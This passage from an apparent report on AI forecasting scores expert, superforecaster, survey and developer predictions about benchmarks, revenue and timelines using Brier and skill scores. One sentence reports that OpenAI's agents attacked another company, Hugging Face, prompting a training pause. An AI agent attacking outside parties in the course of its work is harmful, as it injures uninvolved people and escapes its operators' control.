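| 8 hours | 0.29 | −1.88 |

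The experts are sure to beat the no-change forecast unless METR revises the Mythos figure downwards. They will beat the trend forecast only if the final horizon is below 4.9 hours. Panelists who answered after 8 May could have known the Mythos result, so anyone scoring individuals should check when each panelist replied.

Settling the question may also require deciding which version of METR's test counts. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. A figure from the new tasks wouldn't be quite what the panelists were predicting in the spring.

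Specialists who work on these measurements have been surprised too. The METR researcher made forecasts in early 2026 and, only a month later, judged them "much too conservative" about software engineering. At the time of the forecasts, the leading model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human about five hours, and the long-run pace implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

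Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected an AI model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Superforecasters have also revised their expectations more. The institute twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The 2022 tournament result is therefore a poor reason to assume that superforecasters are more pessimistic or less accurate than experts about AI today.

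The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published an accuracy report for LEAP as a whole, and the few forecasts that can be checked are mostly about benchmarks. Another question, which the institute reported on in February 2026, was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The parity reported in July falls short of that. The institute planned to collect a new round of superforecaster answers in the autumn.

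Benchmark results may again be one-sided. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If he is right, an expert who predicted too slow a rise in the METR figure could still have a fairly accurate idea of how useful the systems are at work.

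Some of LEAP's other questions for 2026 will help test this. The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. The leading AI companies were valued at $14.2 million per employee in late 2025, and the median expert saw a 25% chance that this figure would be $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more.

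## How accurate have forecasters who expect fast progress been?

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores. People who expect fast progress could have been more accurate, or could have overestimated the scores just as badly. The best evidence comes from a survey of forecasts for 2025 that AI Digest, a website of AI explainers, ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project.

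### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their own contacts, so the respondents were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that most of those had five years or less.

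Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The next table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. We calculated the skill scores ourselves from absolute errors, using the starting value as the no-change forecast. The last column uses a different starting value, given in brackets. This value is an average over more months of 2024 for public concern, and a later or corrected figure elsewhere.

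| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change | Skill with the other starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.94 (0.61) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.23 (71.7%) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 0.46 (45%) |
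| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | – |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 (24%) |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 0.40 ($6.4 billion) |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 | −6.9 (0.45%) |

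On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a model that beats the expert's solution scores above 1. The annualised revenue figures are one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. Adding up the errors on the four benchmarks scored in percentages gives an overall skill score of 0.75. The forecasters erred in both directions, overestimating the score on SWE-bench Verified by seven points and underestimating the score on Cybench by 20. Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend on Cybench, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

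Outside the benchmarks, these forecasters predicted only about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual public concern. The public concern forecast was off by only 1.4 percentage points, but its skill score was −4.6 because concern hardly changed and a no-change forecast therefore had a tiny error. The outcome also depends on which months are counted. Planned Obsolescence gives a figure of 1% for public concern in December 2025 alone, which would raise the skill score to −0.6.

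### Where the starting value comes from

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Its skill score is 0.73 if the no-change forecast is 55%, but only 0.23 if it is 71.7%, the score OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. The actual score was nine points above 71.7%, so the forecast's seven-point error was only slightly smaller than the nine-point error from assuming no change.

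Neither starting value is quite right. Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's score of 71.7% because o3 had five attempts at each problem and only the best attempt counted. The highest eligible score rose from 55% to 62% during December. Starting from 62% gives a skill score of 0.62.

The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The 35% figure is fairer for judging what respondents did with the information they had, but 45% gives a better idea of how much progress there was to predict. Using the later or corrected value for every benchmark that has one lowers the combined skill score for the four percentage benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.64.

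The announcement of o3 also split the respondents into two groups with different information. The survey's leaderboard lists 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI reports that the early group's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percentage points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high. By our calculation, the early group's skill score is about 0.22 against a baseline of the original 2%, and the later group's is about 0.40 against a baseline of o3's 24%.

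The pooled median scores 0.98 because the two errors cancelled out. Combining forecasts often improves them, but here the result depended on how many people happened to answer before the announcement. If a larger share had answered early, the median would have been lower and the score worse, even though no one's beliefs were different. An analyst should therefore score the early and late answers separately.

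### Harder tests than no change

A forecast of no change is a weak baseline for a year when scores on the four percentage benchmarks rose by 26 to 48 points. Extrapolating a trend gives a better baseline, but when records are short, the result can depend heavily on the type of trend chosen. The best OSWorld score roughly doubled from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 43% for the end of 2025, and the survey's skill score against this baseline is 0.58. Assuming instead that the score keeps doubling every eight months gives about 69%, which lowers the survey's skill score to −2.8 (our arithmetic).

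Extrapolating a trend can also go wrong when the starting figure is old, as happened with revenue. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the $4.7 billion in the questionnaire by two or three. Tripling it gives $14.1 billion, which is slightly less accurate than their median forecast. Most of the $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, so the forecast had to cover 16 months of growth instead of 12.

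The questionnaire contained enough information to extrapolate revenue growth. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion in the eight months to August 2024, and would reach $18.2 billion by December 2025 at the same rate. Anthropic had reportedly been on course to grow tenfold in 15 months, to $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that rate gives $6.3 billion. With xAI unchanged at $0.1 billion, the total is about $25 billion. We calculate that the survey's median has a skill score of about −1.5 against this trend. However, it is easy to pick a good period in hindsight. OpenAI's reported revenue rose by only 6% between June and August 2024, and extending that trend would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

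Epoch AI agrees that the old figure explains part of the error. It estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected rapid progress did not foresee that the companies' revenue would grow almost fivefold in 2025.

### Risk ratings

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI dropped the category.

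The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that even odds would score. The skill score is −0.03 against even odds but 0.74 against a forecast that no rating would rise (our arithmetic). Almost two-thirds of the error comes from the weapons question. In May 2025 the organisers expected to leave that question unsettled because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without the weapons question, the skill score against even odds would be 0.44.

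Many respondents doubted that a model could help experts invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents were wrong not to expect that.

### Did expecting faster progress help?

Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI reports average accuracy scores of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second, on a leaderboard that ran from around −6 to 2, where higher is better. The p-value was 0.39, meaning that two equally accurate groups would show a gap at least this large 39% of the time by chance.

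The respondents forecast the benchmarks well, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, the accurate forecasts put human-level machine intelligence on track for that date. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the results give no reason to prefer 2030 to their dates.

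One explanation is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was once around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI, which a one-year test of benchmark forecasts can't settle.

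Several well-known forecasters did well individually. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, came third out of 413, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks highly in forecasting contests, came 14th. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3.

Lifland kept his own result anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided the outcomes. The published ranks cover only staff who agreed to share their names, so they may make the group as a whole look more accurate than it was. Each of the three did worst, relative to other respondents, on a question where he had predicted faster progress than occurred. They gained most from the question on Cybench, where they expected more progress than the median respondent, and the one on public concern, where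 they expected a smaller increase.

Cotra earned a top rank because most other respondents did worse overall, but she still made large errors. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue prediction of about $17 billion was hardly better than the median respondent's.

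About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If they were well calibrated, roughly 80% of these ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
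| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across all respondents, 81% of the ranges for benchmarks contained the actual outcome, compared with 65% for revenue and public concern (our arithmetic). The respondents were therefore well calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about the other two questions. This is weaker evidence than 906 independent ranges would provide, because all the ranges on a question were checked against the same outcome. A surprising year for revenue would make many respondents look overconfident at once.

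### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. The scenario describes AI development up to superintelligence and includes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace those predictions implied. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

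A pace of 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means that it was half as fast. The group sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories and combined the results for each category, getting a pace between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of what AI can do.

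The results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April, so the increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace (our arithmetic). When the predicted change is quick, a delay of a few months can therefore result in a very low pace.

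For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the group calculated a pace of 1.04 using a central run of its April 2025 model and 0.66 using the curve it originally published, which contained an error. An outside grader would probably use the published curve, because that is what readers saw.

### Why pace is not skill

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. The forecast was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5. The skill score is 1 − 10.5/2.5, or −3.2 (our arithmetic), so the scenario did much worse than a forecast of no change would have.

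The score rose by 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, a pace of 19%. For a single quantity measured this way, the pace determines the skill score. If the actual change is r times the predicted change, the forecast's error is |1 − r| times the predicted change and the no-change error is r times the predicted change. The skill score against no change is therefore 2 − 1/r when r is between 0 and 1, and 1/r when r is larger.

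| Actual change divided by predicted change | Skill against no change |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |

A forecast of change is more accurate than a forecast of no change only if more than half of the predicted change happens. If progress is slower than that, the skill score can fall without limit, even though the pace of progress stays above zero.

The 0.46 in the table can't be taken as the skill score of *AI 2027*, because the 65% is an average over different predictions, and opposite errors can cancel in an average. If one quantity moved at 0.3 times the predicted pace and another at 1.7 times, the average pace would be 1, although the skill scores would be −1.3 and 0.59. Average pace measures whether a scenario was too fast or too slow overall. It doesn't measure the size of the typical error or compare the scenario with a rival forecast.

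Pace is still useful for revising the scenario, and the AI Futures Project uses it that way. In the original scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project has revised its expectations repeatedly since *AI 2027* appeared. Its timelines lengthened over 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for full coding automation from three years to one, which makes his forecast date earlier even if measured progress stays the same.

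Lifland and colleagues later added two inputs to the group's model, the speed-up of programmers and revenue, and they prefer the first. The prediction for a related measure, the speed-up of AI software research, was among those running behind pace in 2025, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the year.

### The missing expert survey

These results compare the forecasters only with simple rules. No expert panel seems to have answered the AI Digest questions at the same time, so the results don't show whether the forecasters beat surveyed experts. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey also answered in December 2024, but its even-chance year of 2042 and the AI Digest survey's 2030 are both too far in the future to score. LEAP did not start until the summer of 2025.

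A panel that gave a lower median than the AI Digest respondents on all seven questions in the first table would have made larger errors on five of them. It would have been closer on public concern, and also on SWE-bench Verified if its forecast was above about 74%. Nobody recorded experts' forecasts for these questions, but experts have often expected slower progress. If they did so on all seven, the AI Digest respondents probably outperformed them on most.

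Metaculus carried the same questions, but an early snapshot of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows only three to five forecasters per question. They predicted 77.3% on SWE-bench Verified, closer to the actual result than AI Digest's 88%, but only 14% on FrontierMath. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a later estimate of 42.4% from 22 people. These forecasters could have seen o3's result by then, so their estimate is weak evidence of who had more foresight.

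### Does the 2026 edition fill the gap?

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, again open to anyone, that closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. LEAP's late-2025 round came only weeks earlier, but it covered hiring, company valuations, data centres and a different coding benchmark.

The closest match is on METR's time horizons. AI Digest asked what the horizon's doubling time would be in 2026, measured by fitting a line through the preceding year's record-setting models. LEAP instead asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, and its median expert's answer implies a doubling time of about seven months. On the betting site Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the AI Digest question, and its traders gave about even odds to a doubling time below 3.9 months. The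 traders clearly expected faster growth than the experts, but the questions differ too much to calculate a proper skill score.

Some individual forecasts for 2026 will be easier to score. Cotra predicted 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The record stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast nearly matches the trend and can't show much skill against it. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had a higher median, about 174 (our calculation). For METR's time horizon at 50% success, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Cotra's median as 24 hours, so she will beat a trend forecast of 20 hours if the result is above 22.

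*AI 2027* and the LEAP experts also both forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. A central run of the scenario's original model gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours at 40 hours a week. The median LEAP expert predicted 3.4 hours. By absolute error, the scenario will be closer only if the horizon exceeds about 62 hours. By ratio, which suits a quantity that keeps doubling, the threshold is about 20 hours (our arithmetic). The experts answered a year later, so a closer forecast from them would not prove that they had more foresight in April 2025.

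## Can AI developers' own predictions be scored?

The AI Digest respondents answered fixed questions by a fixed date, which made their forecasts easy to score. To score developers' predictions, an analyst first has to establish exactly what they said. The table lists six predictions by OpenAI, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Jack Clark.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Probability | Outcome so far |
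|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation (Amodei) | 2023 | 2026 | None | Hit, according to his interviewer |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | None | Miss, according to outside graders; Amodei disagrees |
| AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything (Amodei) | January 2025 | End of 2027 | "Most likely" | Open |
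| An automated research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | None | Hit, according to OpenAI |
| An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | None | Open |
| An AI model that can train its own successor without human help (Clark) | May 2026 | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; about 60% | Open |

The oldest prediction is the clearest hit. In early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled Amodei's prediction from three years earlier about hour-long conversations and told him it had been right. Patel was still dissatisfied because he had assumed that a system capable of them would also automate much office work. The prediction as he recalled it didn't mention jobs, so it counts as a hit, although Patel cited no formal test.

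### The share of code written by AI

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said of a world in which AI writes 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Only the first statement could turn out wrong, because the second says only that something is possible. Fortune (2025) quoted the word "may", but a photo caption omitted it and said Amodei predicted that AI would write all code within a year, so anyone who graded the caption would mark him wrong for a claim he hadn't made.

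Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied the prediction only to Anthropic, which it treated as the charitable reading. About seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI was writing roughly half of Anthropic's merged code (code added to a shared codebase), although some teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script, including scripts run once and discarded, would bring the share closer to 90%. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't fully check it.

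Amodei has judged his prediction more favorably. Redwood Research quotes him as saying in autumn 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when the interviewer pressed him, that it was true of many teams. He told Patel that it had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a company figure of more than 80% of merged code. The prediction very probably missed its deadline, because Anthropic would be very unlikely to have chosen that figure if the share had already passed 90% in September 2025.

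Even if the prediction had been correct, it would have meant less than it seems to. Amodei himself called the share of lines of code written by AI a "very weak criterion". In early 2026, he estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at about 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

### One prediction in many wordings

The prediction that AI will surpass almost everyone has no single authoritative wording. In a January 2025 essay, quoted by 404 Media, Amodei wrote that this was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In Davos the same month, according to Windows Central, he said he didn't know whether it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying there that "we will have" such systems by 2026 or 2027. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave the timing as "possibly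 by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly" by 2030.

An analyst might read "we will have" as a 95% probability, "most likely" as 65% and "possibly" as 30%. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, the squared errors would be 0.90, 0.42 and 0.09, so the choice of quotation could change the error tenfold.

Amodei has also given numbers. In March 2025 he spoke of two, three or "maybe four" years and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. In early 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% sure it would happen within ten years and had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to three. The 2025 forecast and the shorter 2026 forecast both run to about early 2029. At face value, his probability fell from about 75% to 50% in a year, although he told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected. The 2025 figure may instead have been his confidence that progress would continue at all. An analyst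 should score the two as separate forecasts, each with its own date, and note the ambiguity.

Amodei's claim is demanding. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and do anything a person can do through a computer. When a moderator in Davos asked him in January 2026 whether he stood by his prediction of 2026 or 2027, he replied that it would not be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum. If such an AI arrives a year or two late, his prediction will still count as wrong on a yes-or-no question with a 2027 deadline.

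### Goals and the power to meet them

OpenAI calls its research intern a goal, although The Information called the announcement a "very specific prediction". A company may set an ambitious date to motivate employees, even if it has only a 40% chance of meeting it, or a safe date to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. A target therefore doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a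 human four to eight hours. These interventions don't refute the claim, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. But the definition also includes tasks that take a few days, and the intervention figure doesn't cover tasks longer than eight hours. An analyst could count the goal as a hit, but should mark it as self-judged.

OpenAI can assign staff and computing power to meet its own targets, and Anthropic can raise the share of its code that AI writes by encouraging employees to use its models for everything. Most surveyed experts have no such influence. A developer's good score may therefore reflect its control over the outcome more than its forecasting skill. The score can still help someone decide which predicted date to believe, but the developer may not be as accurate about outcomes it doesn't control, such as unemployment.

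Developers can also prevent their predictions from coming true. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Clark co-wrote the June 2026 post in which, according to Fortune, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause. If other companies paused in response to this warning, his forecast about AI training its successor could fail as a result.

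One option is to score developers' forecasts only if nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project attaches this condition to its own dates. But it can be hard to tell whether a slowdown has occurred. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that decline.

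### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of Clark's post, and investors had valued it at almost $1 trillion. Redwood Research argues that Amodei has an incentive to suggest that AI is progressing quickly and that his predictions were right. The Brier score doesn't measure motives, but an analyst can check whether a developer's errors tend to favor the company. The missed prediction about code erred in that direction, since it put the 90% share three to six months away, while Redwood Research expected it to take nine to 15 months.

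Spending could be better evidence of what developers believe than their stated predictions, because a wrong decision is costly. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if it expected such capable AI so soon. Amodei answered that he was less sure about how quickly revenue would follow the technology than about the technology itself. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and its revenue arrived a year late. His answer is consistent with his stated dates, but it means Anthropic's spending can't confirm them.

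The best argument for listening to developers is that they have inside knowledge. OpenAI's post contains figures on its agents' success rates and its researchers' working habits that no surveyed expert could have collected. If this knowledge helps, developers should predict the next few months especially well.

The existing predictions hardly test whether inside information improves forecasts. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 455* that he relied primarily on public information, such as research papers and benchmark results. Insiders can also misread what they see. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them more productive, when it had made them about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the benefits within Anthropic were unambiguous.

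Redwood Research would like Anthropic to make more predictions about the next three to 12 months, with clear criteria. It worries that its own criticism could discourage such predictions, and promises to praise company leaders who make meaningful predictions. A developer that makes only vague statements can't get a bad score, so graders should give credit for making checkable forecasts even when some turn out wrong.

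### Who picks the quotations?

Each year the blogger jessicata collects AI predictions and grades earlier ones. Of 11 graded predictions about 2025, by developers and others, one was correct, one partly correct and nine false to varying degrees. The nine include Amodei's claim about code and a forecast by Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. Most of the 11 overestimated AI. The blogger calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

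Only one of the 11 predictions included a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would, in 2025, solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. None did, so his squared error is 0.36.

A different selection would make developers look more cautious. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and kept to roughly that timeline in January 2026. Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman appears in Gizmodo's article as a sceptic of superintelligence, but jessicata's collection includes his prediction that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026.

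Developers also choose which of their past predictions to mention. Amodei told an audience in March 2025 that around 2019 his group had foreseen that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. He may be right, but an analyst can't count a successful prediction without a dated record of it and of the predictions that failed. The best protection against this selection is to choose the sources in advance, for example every public interview by five named executives in one year, and to write down every dated claim before checking any outcomes.

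### How often must a bold claim come true?

Suppose a developer gives probability p to each of many claims, surveyed experts give each a lower probability q, and a share f of the claims comes true. The developer's Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2fp + p²

and the experts' is f − 2fq + q². Subtracting the second from the first gives

(p − q)(p + q − 2f)

The forecaster whose probability is closer to the share of claims that come true gets the lower, better score. Since p is greater than q, the developer has the lower score only if f is greater than the midpoint, (p + q)/2. For example, if the developer says 90% and the experts say 20%, more than 55% of the claims must come true for the developer to score better. The table gives the scores we calculated for several shares.

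| Share of claims that come true | Developer's Brier score (90%) | Experts' Brier score (20%) | Developer's skill against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.16 | −3.06 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.75 |
| 55% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

If experts expected 20% of a developer's claims to come true and 40% do, the developer still scores worse than the experts. The developer scores better than them if 60% come true, despite being badly overconfident.

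The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does. To break even, a developer who says 90% needs 55% of the claims to come true under the Brier score and 58% under the logarithmic score. A developer who says 99% needs about 60% under the Brier score and 73% under the logarithmic score. Gizmodo reports that Musk gave a "100%" chance of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If that doesn't happen, his logarithmic score will be infinitely bad.

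When the probabilities vary from claim to claim, the developer scores better than the surveyed experts if the sum of (p − q) × (o − (p + q)/2) is positive, where p is the developer's probability, q is the experts' probability, and o is 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that didn't. This gives more weight to claims on which the two sides disagree more.

The same rule also helps compare forecasts of a single unresolved event. Clark gives about a 60% chance that a model will be able to train its successor by the end of 2028. Against a survey forecast of 20%, his would have the lower expected error if the true chance were above 40%. But the event needs a precise definition first. Early in his essay, it is an AI that "could plausibly" build its successor, and near the end it is a leading model that can train one. A lenient judge could declare the first version met much earlier. Axios'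 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him as calling the event "more likely than not", which could mean anything above 50%.

### Scoring a statement without a probability

If a developer's statement gives no probability, an analyst can still score it by trying a range of plausible ones. The next table does this for a claim to which experts gave a 20% probability. It shows the experts' squared error minus the developer's, rather than the ratio of the two, because ratios are misleading for a single claim.

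| Assumed probability | Advantage if the claim comes true | Advantage if it doesn't | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35% |
| 65% | 0.52 | −0.38 | 42.5% |
| 80% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.64 | −0.86 | 57.5% |

If the developer wins, or loses, across the whole range, the missing probability doesn't matter. Otherwise the analyst should report where the result changes.

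Redwood Research imputed a probability to Amodei's claim about code, reasoning that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about 4.5 months and might give 65% to the event happening within six. It then guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which on the logarithmic score means giving the actual outcome a little over twice the probability he did. If Amodei gave 65% to the event happening within six months, he gave 35% to it not happening. A forecaster who gave 70% to it not happening would have beaten him by one bit, and a forecaster who was certain would have beaten him by 1.5 bits, the most possible (our arithmetic).

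Whether a prediction is judged a hit or a miss can affect its score more than the probability imputed to it. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Clark cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, which makes the prediction a hit. At an 80% success rate, however, the longest task length reported by May 2026 was 3.1 hours, which would make it a miss.

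Three of these five handpicked predictions are hits on the more generous readings. No survey asked experts about these claims, so we use an invented 20% as the experts' probability for each. The developers would then outscore the experts at any probability we assume for the developers below 100%. If OpenAI's self-judged hit counted as a miss, leaving two hits out of five, the developers would outscore the experts only if their probabilities were below 60%. If Schrittwieser's prediction also counted as a miss, the developers would score worse than the experts at any probability above 20%.

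Scoring the date instead of a yes-or-no outcome gives credit for near misses. If AI's share of Anthropic's merged code reached 90% after 18 months, Amodei's implied median of 4.5 months would be off by 13.5 months. A forecaster who expected it to take more than 31.5 months would be further off, but would still score better than Amodei on whether it happened within six months.

### Why a hit rate is not a skill score

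The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions for the following year and then grades them itself. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits don't count, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count in full (the last figure is our calculation).

We can't judge skill from these figures without knowing how likely the events seemed beforehand. The next table assumes each prediction was made with 70% confidence and counts only full hits. It compares the results with those of hypothetical experts who gave every prediction the same lower probability (our calculations).

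| Experts' probability | Hit rate needed to beat them | Authors' skill at a hit rate of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.5% | 0.31 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.19 |

The same record is impressive if experts thought the events very unlikely, but poor if they gave them a 50% chance. The result also depends on how partial hits are scored, since giving them half credit would make the hit rate high enough to beat experts who said 30%.

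Someone who had said "no" to all 69 of the report's predictions would have been right 36 times if partial hits count as failures, and only 23 times if they count as successes. Neither score is very good, even though, according to the report, most of its predictions concern unlikely events and predicting nothing unusual would "score well and say nothing".

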